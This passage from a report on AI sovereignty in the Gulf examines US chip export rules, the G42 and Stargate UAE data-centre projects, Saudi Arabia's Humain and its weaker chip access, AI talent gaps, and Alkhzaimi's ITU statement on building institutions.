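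The rule also affects the small firms that Alkhzaimi wants to help. A start-up in Dubai that wants its own advanced chips needs permission from Washington. Without it, the start-up would presumably rent computing power from G42 or one of the American companies. That would be close to the concentration she complained about.

Capital is less of a problem, and the UAE has done more to supply it than to open its markets. Ray and colleagues count more than 5,600 start-ups in the UAE, and one Dubai fund has a billion dirhams (about $270 million) to invest. But much of the money comes from funds linked to the government, whose priorities influence which ventures get backing.

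American politics could change the terms. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that Senator Elizabeth Warren had attacked the July rule. Warren cited the risk that technology could reach China, and she said the royal behind G42 had secretly bought a stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that leading members of Congress from both parties were calling in November for new chip controls in the annual defence bill.

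### Foreign data centres and foreign specialists

The UAE's largest AI project is also a joint one: G42 and several US companies are building Stargate UAE, a 1,000-megawatt cluster on a campus planned for 5,000 megawatts. For comparison, Ray and colleagues put the country's data centre capacity at 414 megawatts in May 2026. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE should start running in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. G42 hopes to sell AI services abroad, which would make the UAE a supplier to other countries even though the chips are American.

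Under US pressure, G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed Huawei equipment from its data centres. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the UAE "cannot work with both sides". A separate company with the same chairman then took over G42's China investment fund, so the break with China was less complete than it looked. The UAE's AI infrastructure also faces a military risk, as Iran has threatened it during the conflict that began in February 2026.

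Hatem Dowidar, who runs the Emirati telecoms group e&, described the same pressure at a Dubai summit in February. According to Arab News' *As world fractures, experts weigh in on the politics of AI* (2026), he warned that countries using one side's technology increasingly can't use the other's. He thought the Gulf states were ahead because they had invested early in local infrastructure.

The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya told the summit that open-source models offer the clearest path to sovereignty, because they give users "total transparency". That is an exaggeration, since developers often release a model without its training data. But a country can run an open model in its own data centres, and nobody abroad can switch it off. Open models would also give researchers something like the open platforms Alkhzaimi asked for, though countries would still need chips to run them.

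Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Ray and colleagues cite a Stanford index that ranks the UAE 22nd of 24 countries for its concentration of AI talent, and a LinkedIn index that ranks it last of 20 for AI literacy skills. The country has created new visas to attract skilled foreigners, but they may leave if other countries offer more.

Al Kuwaiti nevertheless told Combs that the UAE would become a "net exporter" of cybersecurity talent. The government had recently announced a Google-backed cybersecurity centre that officials expect to bring more than 20,000 jobs. But if most of those jobs go to foreigners rather than trained Emiratis, the UAE will still be importing its experts.

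The UAE both develops and deploys AI. It makes its own models, including some for Arabic, which American companies have served less well. The label "deployment structure" fits the country's hardware quite well, but it would be unfair to its work on models.

### Saudi Arabia's weaker position

Saudi Arabia also has its own Arabic model, ALLaM, which the state-backed company Humain now runs, but it has worse access to chips than the UAE. Freifeld notes that in July the US promoted the UAE to a group of countries that doesn't include Saudi Arabia, so Humain can't count on the same treatment as G42.

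Hancock's figures show the gap between Saudi plans and American export approvals. In November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. On the same day the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips to both Humain and G42. Even if Humain could buy 35,000 by itself, that would be about 6% of its plan. In October 2026 Humain announced a further project with Nvidia for around 27,000 processors, with the first phase due to begin by the end of the year.

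Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia will host American companies. Elon Musk has announced a 500-megawatt data centre there with Humain, and it too will run on Nvidia chips.

### Can poorer countries do the same?

Other emerging economies mostly could not copy the UAE's approach, at least for chips and data centres. In the July rule, the Commerce Department justified the UAE's new status partly by the country's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran and by its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Hardly any other emerging economy could offer either.

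Ray and colleagues also advise against copying the UAE wholesale and accept that many countries can't match its state investment. Their research centre receives some funding from the UAE embassy, though not for this study, so the centre had little reason to play down the UAE's model. Ray and colleagues think other countries could more easily borrow its long-term planning, coordinating bodies and broad AI training.

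The RSIS commentary suggests a different route for small states, which is to become hard to replace somewhere in the AI supply chain and build enough at home to survive being cut off. Singapore, for instance, hosts more than 70 data centres and is spending over S$1 billion (about $785 million) on a strategy that includes tripling its AI specialists to 15,000. But the commentary's main examples, including Singapore, Switzerland, Finland and Ireland, are rich countries.

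A poorer country would probably do better to start with Chaudhry's four-foot fence and a testing laboratory like Spain's. It could then adapt open models to its own languages, which takes far less computing power than training new ones. That would fall well short of sovereignty, but it would give local researchers some of the practice that Alkhzaimi says they lack.

### Her statement to the ITU

When she joined the ITU's advisory board in February 2026, Alkhzaimi said the challenge was "not only to accelerate innovation". According to Emirates 247, she wanted emerging technologies to produce "real economic value, sustainable institutional capabilities, and societal trust". She also mentioned widening inequality.

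At Davos she had talked about access to money, markets and research tools, and here she adds institutions. A country can lose that access quickly, but an institution that keeps its staff and knowledge can outlast a chip deal or a change of government. The focus on institutions also fits her work in research translation.

She didn't say how to measure any of these goals, who should pay for them, or what to do when they conflict. For example, Stargate UAE could bring in a lot of money while leaving Emirati engineers with little control over its technology. She said governance should rest on "economic intelligence, systemic resilience, and a long-term development vision", but a government could use those principles to justify either approving or rejecting such a project.
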